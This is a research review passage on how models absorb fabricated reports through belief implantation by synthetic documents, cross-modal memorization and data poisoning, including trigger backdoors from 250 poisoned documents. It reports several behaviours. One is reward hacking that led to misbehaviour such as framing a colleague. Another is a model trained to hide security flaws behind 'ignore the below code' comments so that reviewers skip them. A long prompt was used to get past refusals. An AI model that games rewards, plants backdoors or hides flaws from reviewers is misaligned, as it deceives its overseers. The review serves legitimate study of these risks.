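In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 100 invented people. They made 100 training photographs and 100 written descriptions of each person. Then they finetuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with four billion parameters, to name each person from either the photographs or the descriptions.

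A model trained on photographs of people recognised all of them in new photographs and named 62 to 68% of them from written descriptions, depending on what else it learned in the same experiment. A model trained on descriptions named everyone from new descriptions but only about 35% from photographs. Guessing would score 1%, so a lot of knowledge carried over in both directions, with more carrying over from pictures to text.

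This looks much better than the results for jersey numbers, probably because the model had been trained to produce the answer as text. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the name was always in text during training, and the picture was a cue for it. In the jersey test, the number appeared only in the images. For a captioned news photograph, the bridge's name and date are more like the names in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the caption states them. The number of fallen arches is more like a jersey number, because only the picture shows it.

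Facts learned from photographs also combined with other facts better than those learned from descriptions. The researchers taught one model to name people from photographs and, separately, taught it each person's favourite number in text. When they showed it a new photograph and asked for the person's favourite number, it was right 65% of the time. A model trained on descriptions instead of photographs gave the right number from a new description only 11% of the time, although it knew almost all the names and numbers separately. This makes it at least plausible that a model could recognise a bridge in a picture and then use something it had read about that bridge.

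Accuracy improved when each training round used a new photograph or description, and when the model was a larger version of Gemma (up to 27 billion parameters), but both changes did little to close the gap between pictures and text. Wen and colleagues narrowed it more by adding training examples in which the model wrote captions for similar synthetic portraits. Captions for ordinary photographs from another dataset did not help.

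They also tested whether a model learns a detail that is visible but irrelevant to the answer. They printed each person's favourite number on the training photographs while still training the model only to give names. Afterwards, they put either the correct number or another person's number on a photograph and compared how well the model predicted the name. After 100 rounds of training, this comparison distinguished correct numbers from wrong ones with a score of about 70%, where 50% is chance. But the model could almost never state the numbers when they tried to get it to.

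If a date appears on a sign in the fabricated photograph of the Alder Bridge but not in its caption, training may leave a faint trace of the date that the model cannot express in text. But a captioning model might write "a sign reading 3 May" or "two collapsed arches", and that detail would then enter training as text. Pictures with details that no text mentions are probably less common in modern training sets than the original web captions would suggest.

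Corrections made in text may not carry over well to images either. Wen and colleagues trained a model that had learned people's names from photographs to give different names in response to written descriptions. It mostly stopped giving the old names for descriptions, but its accuracy on photographs fell only slightly. Similarly, a model that has learned to connect a fabricated picture with a collapse might keep doing so after developers correct the claim in text. Nobody has shown this for news events, and a real correction would probably include more than one kind of material.

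### From text to pictures

The same gap exists in the other direction, from text to pictures. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed facts in three unified models using knowledge editing, which adjusts selected weights to alter a specific answer. For example, they might edit a model to call apples blue, then ask it for a picture of an apple without mentioning a colour.

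In text, the edits worked in up to about 92% of cases, but the best model and method produced an image that matched the new fact only 18.5% of the time. The text test was fairly lenient, since it checked only whether the model's most likely next token was the start of the new answer. Accuracy rose by up to 18.6 percentage points when the model wrote out its stored facts about the object before drawing it.

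Gao and colleagues found that the edits often had too little effect on the part of the process that guides the drawing, and that they could be overridden if the model had already learned a strong association with how something looks. A model may therefore draw the Alder Bridge intact but state in text that it collapsed, so the picture would be poor evidence that the model had rejected the false report.

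### Pictures with false claims in the text

The invented jerseys and portraits did not contradict anything the models had already learned, but many fabrications do. *MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of such contradictions, although it was designed to study how models keep up with a changing world.

The benchmark starts with questions about photographs that two open models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both answered correctly. GPT-4o then wrote a different answer to each question, in one case changing an animal's habitat from Canada to Germany. The benchmark labels these roughly 13,500 answers "updated", but GPT-4o made up the changes. In effect, the benchmark measures how well a model learns false claims that come with real photographs.

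After full finetuning, which adjusts all the weights, InternVL2.5 gave the false answer to 35.19% of the questions and Qwen2.5-VL to 38.40%. They gave the true answer to 5.53% and 6.10%, down from 100%. More than half of the responses contained neither answer. For example, several of the retrained models named places such as South America when asked about the animal that had supposedly moved to Germany.

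The training also badly damaged the models' general abilities. InternVL2.5's score on MME, a broad test of visual understanding, fell from 1,688 to 499. Some of the true answers probably disappeared because of this damage, so a model that stopped giving a true answer hadn't necessarily come to believe the false claim.

Fu and colleagues also taught the models true facts about people, films and other subjects that had recently appeared on Wikipedia. InternVL2.5 answered 17.44% of these questions correctly, about half its rate for the false claims. Fu and colleagues suggest that it is easier for a model to change a fact about something familiar than to learn about something new, though the comparison is rough because the two sets cover different subjects. In multiple-choice questions, the models instead did worse on the false claims than on the new facts. The options included the true answer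 the models had originally known, and Fu and colleagues think remnants of that knowledge led the models to choose it. If so, a model can give a false claim in answer to an open question even though the claim hasn't fully replaced the truth.

To see whether the false claims carried over to text, Fu and colleagues replaced the photographs in the test with the subject's name, so that "this flower" became "Nymphaea nouchali", for example. The share of false answers fell from 35.19% to 19.78% for InternVL2.5 and from 38.40% to 19.89% for Qwen2.5-VL, so a bit more than half of the effect carried over. More carried over in the other direction. When they trained the models on text alone and tested them with photographs, the shares were 27.64% and 32.16%.

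The false answer was always written out in the training data, and the picture only identified what the answer was about. These results therefore don't show that a model can learn a falsehood from an image alone. They do suggest that a caption such as "this bridge collapsed" can affect what a model says when asked about the Alder Bridge by name, if the model recognises the bridge in the picture.

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMEVOKE, a benchmark with 4,928 items based on CNN stories since 2024 and 4,494 about new Wikipedia subjects. Each training example pairs an image with a written summary of the story. The test uses a different image and a short question, for example about a Nobel Prize winner.

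The study used two models from 2023, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, because they could not have already learned about the stories. Full finetuning raised the share of news questions answered correctly from 7.37% to 21.35% for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 7.75% to 13.35% for Qwen-VL-Chat. These gains are small, but the test was hard for these models. Even with the relevant summary in the prompt, LLaVA-v1.5 answered only 56.78% of the news questions correctly, and Qwen-VL-Chat only 49.98%. Newer models may well learn more from the same material.

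MMEVOKE is the closest of these benchmarks to the Alder Bridge case, because it uses dated events and press photographs. But the events were real, and the summaries described them in words. A model could therefore answer correctly from the summary, using the photograph only to recognise a person or place.

### From attributes to events

A single picture can show a badge's shape, but a collapse is a change, and a photograph of rubble shows only its result. To learn from images alone that the Alder Bridge collapsed, a model would have to recognise the bridge, learn that it used to stand and infer that the rubble came later. It could instead learn that the bridge has always been a ruin.

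Li and colleagues gave each invented object about 25 consistent images. None of these experiments tested conflicting images, such as thousands of photographs of a well-known bridge intact and a few fabricated ones of it in ruins. A model trained on both might draw the intact bridge most of the time and the ruins when a prompt mentions a disaster, but we would learn little from that about what it treats as true.

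They also did not test whether a model treats a picture as evidence. The researchers chose the number 10 for Arvenbrock's jersey, and there is no real jersey to check it against. A model can give the right answer without assessing whether the picture is authentic. Questions with one short answer also don't measure belief depth, which includes whether the model would use the claim elsewhere, for example to send a lorry around the bridge.

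Video could show the change itself, with the bridge standing in one frame and falling in the next. But the video research is no closer to answering the question. Hwang and colleagues trained a language model on video without captions and measured its general skills. *MultiMem* (2026) measures memorisation in models trained on combinations of video, sound and text, but these are contrastive models, which only score how well inputs match and don't produce statements.

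No published experiment seems to have trained a model on fabricated footage of an event and then measured how deeply the model believed the event happened. *VisualMontage* (2026) tests a related question. It selects and orders authentic images to suggest a false conclusion, then tests whether a vision-language model accepts it. However, the model sees the images only when it answers, and its weights don't change.

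## Do models believe false reports they were trained on?

Several teams have tested this with written reports. They trained language models on thousands of invented documents about a false claim, then checked whether the models used the claim, defended it and represented it internally as they represent true statements. Plausible claims often pass all of these checks, while claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world usually fail at least one. Experiments from 2026 suggest that even a claim that does well in such tests may not affect the model as a real belief would.

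### How researchers implant a claim

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, finetuning a model on many machine-written documents that all take a chosen claim for granted. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes the steps. To implant the belief that the Alder Bridge collapsed, researchers would start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the bridge fell on 3 May. It might explain why the bridge fell, who investigated and where the traffic went.

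A language model would summarise this description as a set of key facts, such as the date and the number of fallen arches. For each fact, it would list types of document that might mention it, such as a news report, council minutes or a post on a lorry drivers' forum. It would then sketch several ideas for each type, write the documents and revise them to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders.

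Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, varied the documents for each claim across 18 types, six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. That allows 1,296 combinations per claim.

Training uses next-token prediction, as in pretraining, and each invented document starts with a short tag. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) left the tag out of the loss, so the model never learned to produce it. They also mixed 40,000 invented documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

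None of this material looks like a conversation, so if the finetuned model's reply to a user later includes the claim that the bridge collapsed, that claim has carried over from a very different kind of text.

### Which claims take hold

Wang and colleagues tested twelve false claims, mostly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Four concerned events after the model's training data ended. One of these was that the Jeju Air plane that crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people, had landed safely. Another four changed earlier events. One was that Saudi Arabia had eleven rivals in its bid for the 2034 World Cup, when it had none. The last four were "egregiously false", including claims that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that the answers to sums depend on where you are.

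The tests ranged from multiple-choice to open questions. In the strictest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions and had to reason about which was more likely. Finetuning moved the models toward the false claims in all three groups, but in the strictest test the effect shrank steadily as the claims became less plausible.

Under the false law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force to an eighth, instead of a quarter as in the real law. The finetuned Haiku used the false law when given a physics problem, but picked the real one when it saw both side by side.

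Every model Wang and colleagues tested believed the claims more strongly when trained on more documents, over a range of 10,000 to 80,000. Repeated training on the same documents also strengthened belief in Llama 3.3 70B. Model size mattered less. Three Claude models of increasing capability believed the egregious claims to about the same degree, and in two other families, scores on the harder tests stayed flat or rose with size.

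A more capable model knows more that conflicts with a false claim, but it may also be better at learning from the documents. These Claude models date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues accept that more advanced ones might recover the truth through careful reasoning, a better understanding of the world or knowledge of the technique. The trend across their models is therefore weak evidence about today's much more capable systems.

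### Testing belief depth

A model could pass many of these tests by repeating what it had read. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth. They checked whether the model uses the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it (generality), whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles that of a true statement.

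Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared synthetic document finetuning with two methods that need less compute. The first was prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the best one. The second was AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that changes one association at a time, such as the one between "optimal temperature for cake baking" and "350F".

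The cake claim is a good example to follow through the tests because a reader could find the error by checking any recipe book.

Slocum and colleagues tested how generally the finetuned model applied the false claim about oven temperature. They asked it to write software for a smart oven and to build a web page with a recipe. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the claim, and had the model estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. In a sample answer, the model assumed an oven temperature of 450°F.

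Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the score was

belief rate = answers that fit the false claim / (answers that fit the false claim + answers that fit the truth)

The rates exclude answers that did not clearly fit either, so a high rate does not mean that the claim appeared in every answer. Across the 24 claims, both prompting and document finetuning led models to use the false information widely, though less so in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one aspect of a claim without making related answers coherent.

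The researchers tested how firmly the models held the false claim in three ways. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while finetuned models mostly kept it, and many of the finetuned models tried to persuade Claude with supporting details from the invented world.

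Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently worked. On the cake question, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F. The researchers also found that a model rarely abandons the first answer it reaches in its reasoning, whether that answer is true or false, so some of the implanted beliefs' robustness may come from this general tendency.

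Wang and colleagues had found similar persistence. Their results stayed about the same when they translated the questions into other languages, and later training on mathematics did not weaken the models' false claims. Putting the true account in the prompt reversed the multiple-choice answers but changed the open-ended answers much less.

Slocum and colleagues next tested the models' internal representations with truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. They counted a success only if the probe labelled the false version of a claim true and the true version false. Both prompting and finetuning succeeded for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. Prompted models also gave up their claims under pressure, so passing this test alone is weak evidence that a model believes a claim.

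In an experiment on two smaller Llama 3 models, finetuning raised the probe's score for the false baking instructions, on a scale where 0 is false and 1 is true. The score rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the model with three billion parameters, and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the one with eight billion. After finetuning, the larger model represented the instructions as neither clearly false nor clearly true.

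Slocum and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single eight-billion-parameter model. They combined these with 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to separate true from false, and tested it on the one left out. Without the implanted true facts, a probe could succeed just by detecting that a fact came from invented documents.

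This adversarial probe missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It caught the less plausible kinds of claim, which would include a claim like the cake rule.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge, after document finetuning | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all |
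| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Caught |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Caught |

The model may still believe a claim that the probe flags. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe used features linked to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

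The good results for recent events may also partly reflect which events were chosen. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in many of the false versions, the event never happened. Before training on them, the model already found many of those versions plausible. It is presumably easier to convince a model that a plane landed safely than that it crashed, and likewise harder to convince it of a fabricated disaster such as the Alder Bridge collapse. Still, bridges sometimes fall, so the collapse conflicts with far less of a model's knowledge than a new law of gravity would.

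### What happens to related beliefs

Someone who learns that the Alder Bridge has collapsed will also expect longer journeys and an official inquiry. The experiment on the two smaller Llama models tested whether implanted claims affect related beliefs in the same way. It used three claims, each with 20 related statements that should become more likely if the claim were true. For example, after training on the claim that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, a model should assign a higher probability to the statement that schools updated their science lessons in 2025.

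The table shows the average probe scores before and after finetuning.

| Implanted claim | 3B: claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| New dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Sums depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

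In the 3B model, scores for the related statements rose in all three cases. In the 8B model, they rose only for the claim about sums, although scores for all the claims themselves rose. The 8B model seems to have failed to draw conclusions from the other claims. But the 3B model's scores also changed for unrelated statements that should not have been affected, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, so some of its apparent reasoning may have been a general disturbance. The probe is also imprecise here, since it gave the dwarf planet claim a score of 0.94 before the 3B model was trained on any text about it.

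Finetuning on false claims also made it harder to separate simple truths from simple falsehoods. In the 8B model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap at 0.88 or 0.89, but training on mathematical reasoning lowered it to 0.75, so an unfamiliar kind of text can have a similar effect without any falsehoods.

Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning models on invented documents about a single claim had another side effect. The models became worse at telling whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. If fabricated reports have the same effect, the damage could extend beyond the events in those reports.

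Implanted claims may also have no effect on what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports training models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to direct questions, but not the models' behaviour in practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Training on conversations in which speakers expressed liberal or conservative views did affect the models' behaviour in a practical task that measured gender bias.

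This seems to conflict with the smart oven example, where an implanted claim did affect practical work. The difference may come from the tasks. Software for an oven needs a temperature, so the model has to use some belief about baking. A document about conditions on factory farms gives the model a reason to act differently, but a task may let the model ignore it. If this explanation is right, a model that has absorbed the Alder Bridge report should avoid the bridge when it plans a lorry's route, because the route depends on whether the bridge is open. But it may be no more cautious about other old bridges.

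### A belief that did not guide later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training task, for instance by ending a program before any tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior, presumably because the model then learns that it is following the rules.

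Jose and Stastny tried to instill a belief in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on about 56,000 invented documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. In tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, the trained model endorsed this idea when asked directly and in related tasks. It also held to the idea more than the original model did under adversarial prompts and in debate.

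Next, they trained it on coding problems with exploitable tests. If the model had believed that exploiting the tests was acceptable, learning to do so should not have made it behave worse in other ways. But its overall misbehaviour score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs of a model that had neither the documents nor the instruction. The misbehaviour tests included a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

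The two ranges don't overlap. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so chance alone would produce this result less than 1% of the time. In one of the tests, the documents had caused some misbehaviour before the coding stage, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views. Models that later learned to exploit tests did adopt those views. They conclude that the method can add a new association but has unpredictable effects when it has to override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour.

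These documents taught a judgement about conduct, so the result may not apply to events that happened on a particular date. If it does, the effect of a false report would depend largely on what the model already knows. A report about an obscure bridge mostly adds new information, whereas a report that the Golden Gate Bridge has fallen would have to override thousands of associations with a standing bridge. A model trained on the Golden Gate report might defend it in conversation but continue to learn from new material as if the bridge were intact.

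### Can a prompt produce the same depth?

The debates in *Believe It or Not* showed that prompting is less effective than finetuning at making a model believe a claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to make prompting as effective by training one model to believe any claim placed in a special field of its prompt, without new training for each claim. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects and trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that assumed these facts were true. Each document followed a prompt containing the fact it assumed.

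They then put in facts that the model had never seen. They counted an answer as belief only if it used the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. An answer that began "According to the facts provided" would fail, even if it then used the fact. The original model passed on 9% of simple questions. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on facts from two public datasets.

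The model came close to one finetuned on the individual fact when it made rough estimates and answered questions about consequences. The exception was facts about events after its training data ended, which it had no knowledge of and often attributed to the prompt. It also backed down more easily than the finetuned model when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted the fact.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on facts without mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores further. They warn that this reward is almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. To check this, they used a technique that converts internal activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but seldom in the trained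 model. This is some evidence that the trained model doesn't disbelieve the facts without saying so, but the models tested were small and may not have much capacity to do that.

### Do the models only repeat propaganda?

When Wang and colleagues published their method, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the resulting beliefs would be brittle. He compared the models to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them on the right occasions, and he questioned whether such people truly believed them. He suggested that a model might produce the false claims while a deeper part of it detected that the documents sounded artificial.

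Sam Marks, who worked on the method, replied that the comparison doesn't fit the training. The model is trained on documents that resemble web pages, and the chatbot then turns out to hold the claim too, though nobody rewarded it for reciting a line. When the researchers told a model about the technique and asked it to answer according to what was true, it could not pick out the implanted claims. Marks still regarded the matter as an open empirical question.

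Kulveit agreed that the question was empirical but pointed to a kind of natural experiment. Developers have trained some models to say they have no goals or self-awareness, and users can sometimes make those models doubt these statements by asking them to reflect. He expects implanted beliefs to become less stable as models get better at examining their own thinking.

The objection deserves to be taken seriously partly because a model can pass the early tests by pretending. An independent researcher repeated part of the work by Wang and colleagues with a false claim about honey spoiling. When prompted to pretend to believe the claim, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four of their main tests, higher than the finetuned model. It still scored at or near 100% when given prompts meant to push it back toward the truth. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high score whether a model believes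 a claim or is pretending to, the same difficulty Smith and colleagues had when Gemini played a Secret Service agent.

A model can also act on a claim that it rejects. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents falsely claiming that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then told it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. When shown the true and false versions of the claim, the model nearly always identified the false one, but it still sometimes added such comments to its code.

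Other results fit the propaganda comparison less well. Wang and colleagues implanted false instructions for several dangerous activities in a model, then used a very long prompt to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false instructions, including a recipe for a Molotov cocktail made with orange juice, baking soda and mint. If it had retained the true instructions, it might have given them at this point. Its failure to do so could reflect poor recall rather than sincere belief in the false ones, but it is hard to explain as concealment.

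During the same exchange, another researcher proposed a stricter test. Researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, train it to tell true from false using 50 of them, and see whether it could identify the other 50. If it could, some usable trace of the truth would remain. The adversarial probe used by Slocum and colleagues is similar, but a classifier does the sorting instead of the model. It detected such a trace for the less plausible claims but not for most of the false events.

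The propaganda comparison therefore seems about right for inverse cube gravity, which the model uses in exercises but rejects on reflection. The comparison also predicts that models will disbelieve false reports of plausible events, but nobody has yet found such disbelief. The failure that Jose and Stastny describe suggests this may be because researchers have not looked in the right places.

### From finetuning to pretraining

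Experiments train models on much more invented text than a fabricated report on the open web would contribute. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, half of the training documents treated the same false claim as true. Researchers at Anthropic used 92 million and 150 million tokens of invented text in two versions of a similar experiment on reward hacking, and they call this volume a key limitation. Even 150 million tokens would be only about 0.015% of the roughly one trillion tokens in the main multimodal stage of Qwen3-VL's pretraining.

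The invented documents also agree with each other, while real reports often don't. Wang and colleagues accidentally found some evidence of how much this matters. They first reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief, but later discovered that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts hadn't been given the description of the invented world, so the drafts sometimes contradicted the claim. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. The inconsistent drafts had evidently produced much weaker belief, although they had other defects too.

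In some of the experiments, the model had already seen true reports that contradicted the false ones. One model learned in pretraining that Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf, and later came to accept that he had turned it down. But it saw the true reports first and the false ones last, with many false reports close together. In pretraining, true and false reports are mixed together, so the model's probability for each version tends toward that version's share of the reports, and its answer may depend on how someone words the question. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models favor the claim that appears more often or has more trustworthy-looking sources.

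The artificial style of the documents is probably a smaller problem. Wang and colleagues collected real articles about events that happened after the model's training data ended, and compared training on them with training on the same amount of synthetic text about those events. The model learned the news about as well from the synthetic text as from the real articles, and sometimes better. The events were real, so the study didn't test false reports, but the training loss is calculated the same way for true and false reports.

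The order of training also differs. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model that had already learned to act as a chat assistant, whereas false reports in pretraining come before that stage, and their effect could fade during it. The implanted claims persisted through later training on mathematics, which suggests that they don't fade easily, but a few rounds of mathematics are a mild test compared with the full training of a chatbot.

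The experiments are therefore most informative about fabricated events that many documents describe and almost none deny. The Alder Bridge story could be one if dozens of websites copied it and the highway authority never issued a correction. The results are a poor guide to whether a model would believe a hoax about a famous landmark, because its training data would also contain many true reports about the landmark.

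## How much false material is needed, and do warnings or source labels help?

Researchers who implant false claims in models often use tens of thousands of documents. Far fewer can be enough if the claim is plausible and few other documents contradict it. In one team's tests, warnings that the documents were false made little difference unless the claim was absurd. Models can learn to give some sources more weight than others, but a source gains that weight by agreeing with the rest of the training data or just by repeating its claims, and neither guarantees that the source is right.

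### How a fact builds up during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions and training data. They added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to observe how the model learned new facts. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart (a step is one adjustment of the model's weights), either as exact copies or reworded each time.

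After each step, they measured the log probability the model gave to key phrases in 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were rewordings, and some required the model to combine several statements.

Each time the model was trained on a passage, the log probabilities rose almost at once, then fell as training moved on to other text. Gains therefore accumulate only if part of each one lasts until the next exposure. Suppose a model gives "collapsed" a probability of 1% (a log probability of −4.6) after "The Alder Bridge". Each report of the collapse raises the log probability by 0.3, and the model loses 0.1 before the next report. After 20 reports, the log probability is about −0.6 and the probability about 55%. If the reports are so far apart that the model loses the full 0.3 each time, the probability will still be 1% after a thousand reports.

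Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between repetitions of a fact at which a model's knowledge of it can still build up the "learnability threshold". They estimated this threshold by extending fitted curves, and they accept that the real limit may differ and probably varies between kinds of fact. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the gap depends on the size of the whole collection and how many reports of the story it contains. It doesn't matter much whether websites published the story in one week or over ten years.

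To measure forgetting, they calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last exposure:

R(t) = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log probability of the key phrase, "before" is its value before the model was first trained on the passage, and "peak" is its highest value just after the last exposure. Between steps t₁ and t₂, R fell by roughly a · log(t₂/t₁), where a is a constant fitted to the data. The drop depends on the ratio t₂/t₁, so the model forgot about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

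Exact copies produced larger gains than rewordings, even on reworded test sentences, but the model usually forgot them faster. In a version of OLMo that had read 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a for sentences taken straight from the passages was 0.25 after exact copies and 0.21 after rewordings. In the most trained version, though, the model forgot combinations of statements slightly faster after rewordings. By the end of the test, both methods had raised the log probabilities to a similar level, so ten rewritten versions of the Alder Bridge story would probably teach the claim about as well as ten copies.

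The seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo learned more from each exposure than the one-billion-parameter version. But a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from each exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion. Larger models may therefore pick up a rare hoax more easily, but more pretraining doesn't seem to make a model learn one faster.

### How many documents it takes to implant a belief

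The invented passages about Mars contradicted nothing in OLMo's training data, and the tests measured only the probability of certain phrases. Synthetic document finetuning provides the best figures on claims that contradict what a model already knows and on tests that come closer to measuring belief.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 invented documents, each about 500 tokens long. Models typically began to favor the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. At 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on the simpler tests, while belief in egregious ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, kept growing as documents were added.

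When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller set of documents several times, keeping the amount of training fixed, belief in the plausible claims barely fell. But for one egregious claim, about comments in computer code, the belief rate fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000.

Variety made more difference to how widely the models used a claim. In another test, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when a task involved the claim only indirectly. If this carries over to the open web, a hundred rewrites of one news story might teach a model to say that the Alder Bridge collapsed,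 but the model would be more likely to route a lorry around the bridge if its training data also contained council minutes, bus timetables and complaints about the traffic.

The amount of false material needed also depends on the claim. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for more than half of the variation in how well the training worked across the 24 claims (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale of one to ten, predicted the results less well.

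### When a few hundred documents are enough

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model says or does. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because developers train them on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

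The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the training data.

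The same pattern appeared in a different model trained to switch from English to German, and in chat models finetuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the finetuning tests, using a hundred times more clean data had little effect on the result.

These findings seem to conflict with the learnability threshold. When a 13-billion-parameter model is trained on 260 billion tokens, one of the 250 poisoned documents appears about once every billion tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, one appears about every 48 million tokens, so that model should forget less between documents. The larger model may have learned the behaviour anyway partly because forgetting slows down with time, so a gap 20 times as long doesn't cause 20 times the loss. It probably also learned more from each document, as in the OLMo experiment. If this behaviour has a threshold, it must be a gap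 of more than a billion tokens for a model of that size.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to train models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour that involves no claim about the world. Those documents are a tiny part of the training data but practically all of the documents that contain the trigger, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a large model believe that a bridge has collapsed.

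A claim's influence depends on its share of the documents on the same subject. A hoax about the little-known Alder Bridge would compete with almost as few documents as the trigger does, while one about the Golden Gate Bridge would compete with many. The number of false documents needed for an obscure event may therefore stay roughly constant as training sets grow, but for a famous one it would probably have to grow with the number of true reports.

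The figure of 250 documents may be too low, even for obscure events. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The implanted claims took two to twelve times as much text, in models that had already finished pretraining. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

They also did not test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents with clean ones. A false claim might fade in the same way, unless later training data also contain it.

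### Medical misinformation

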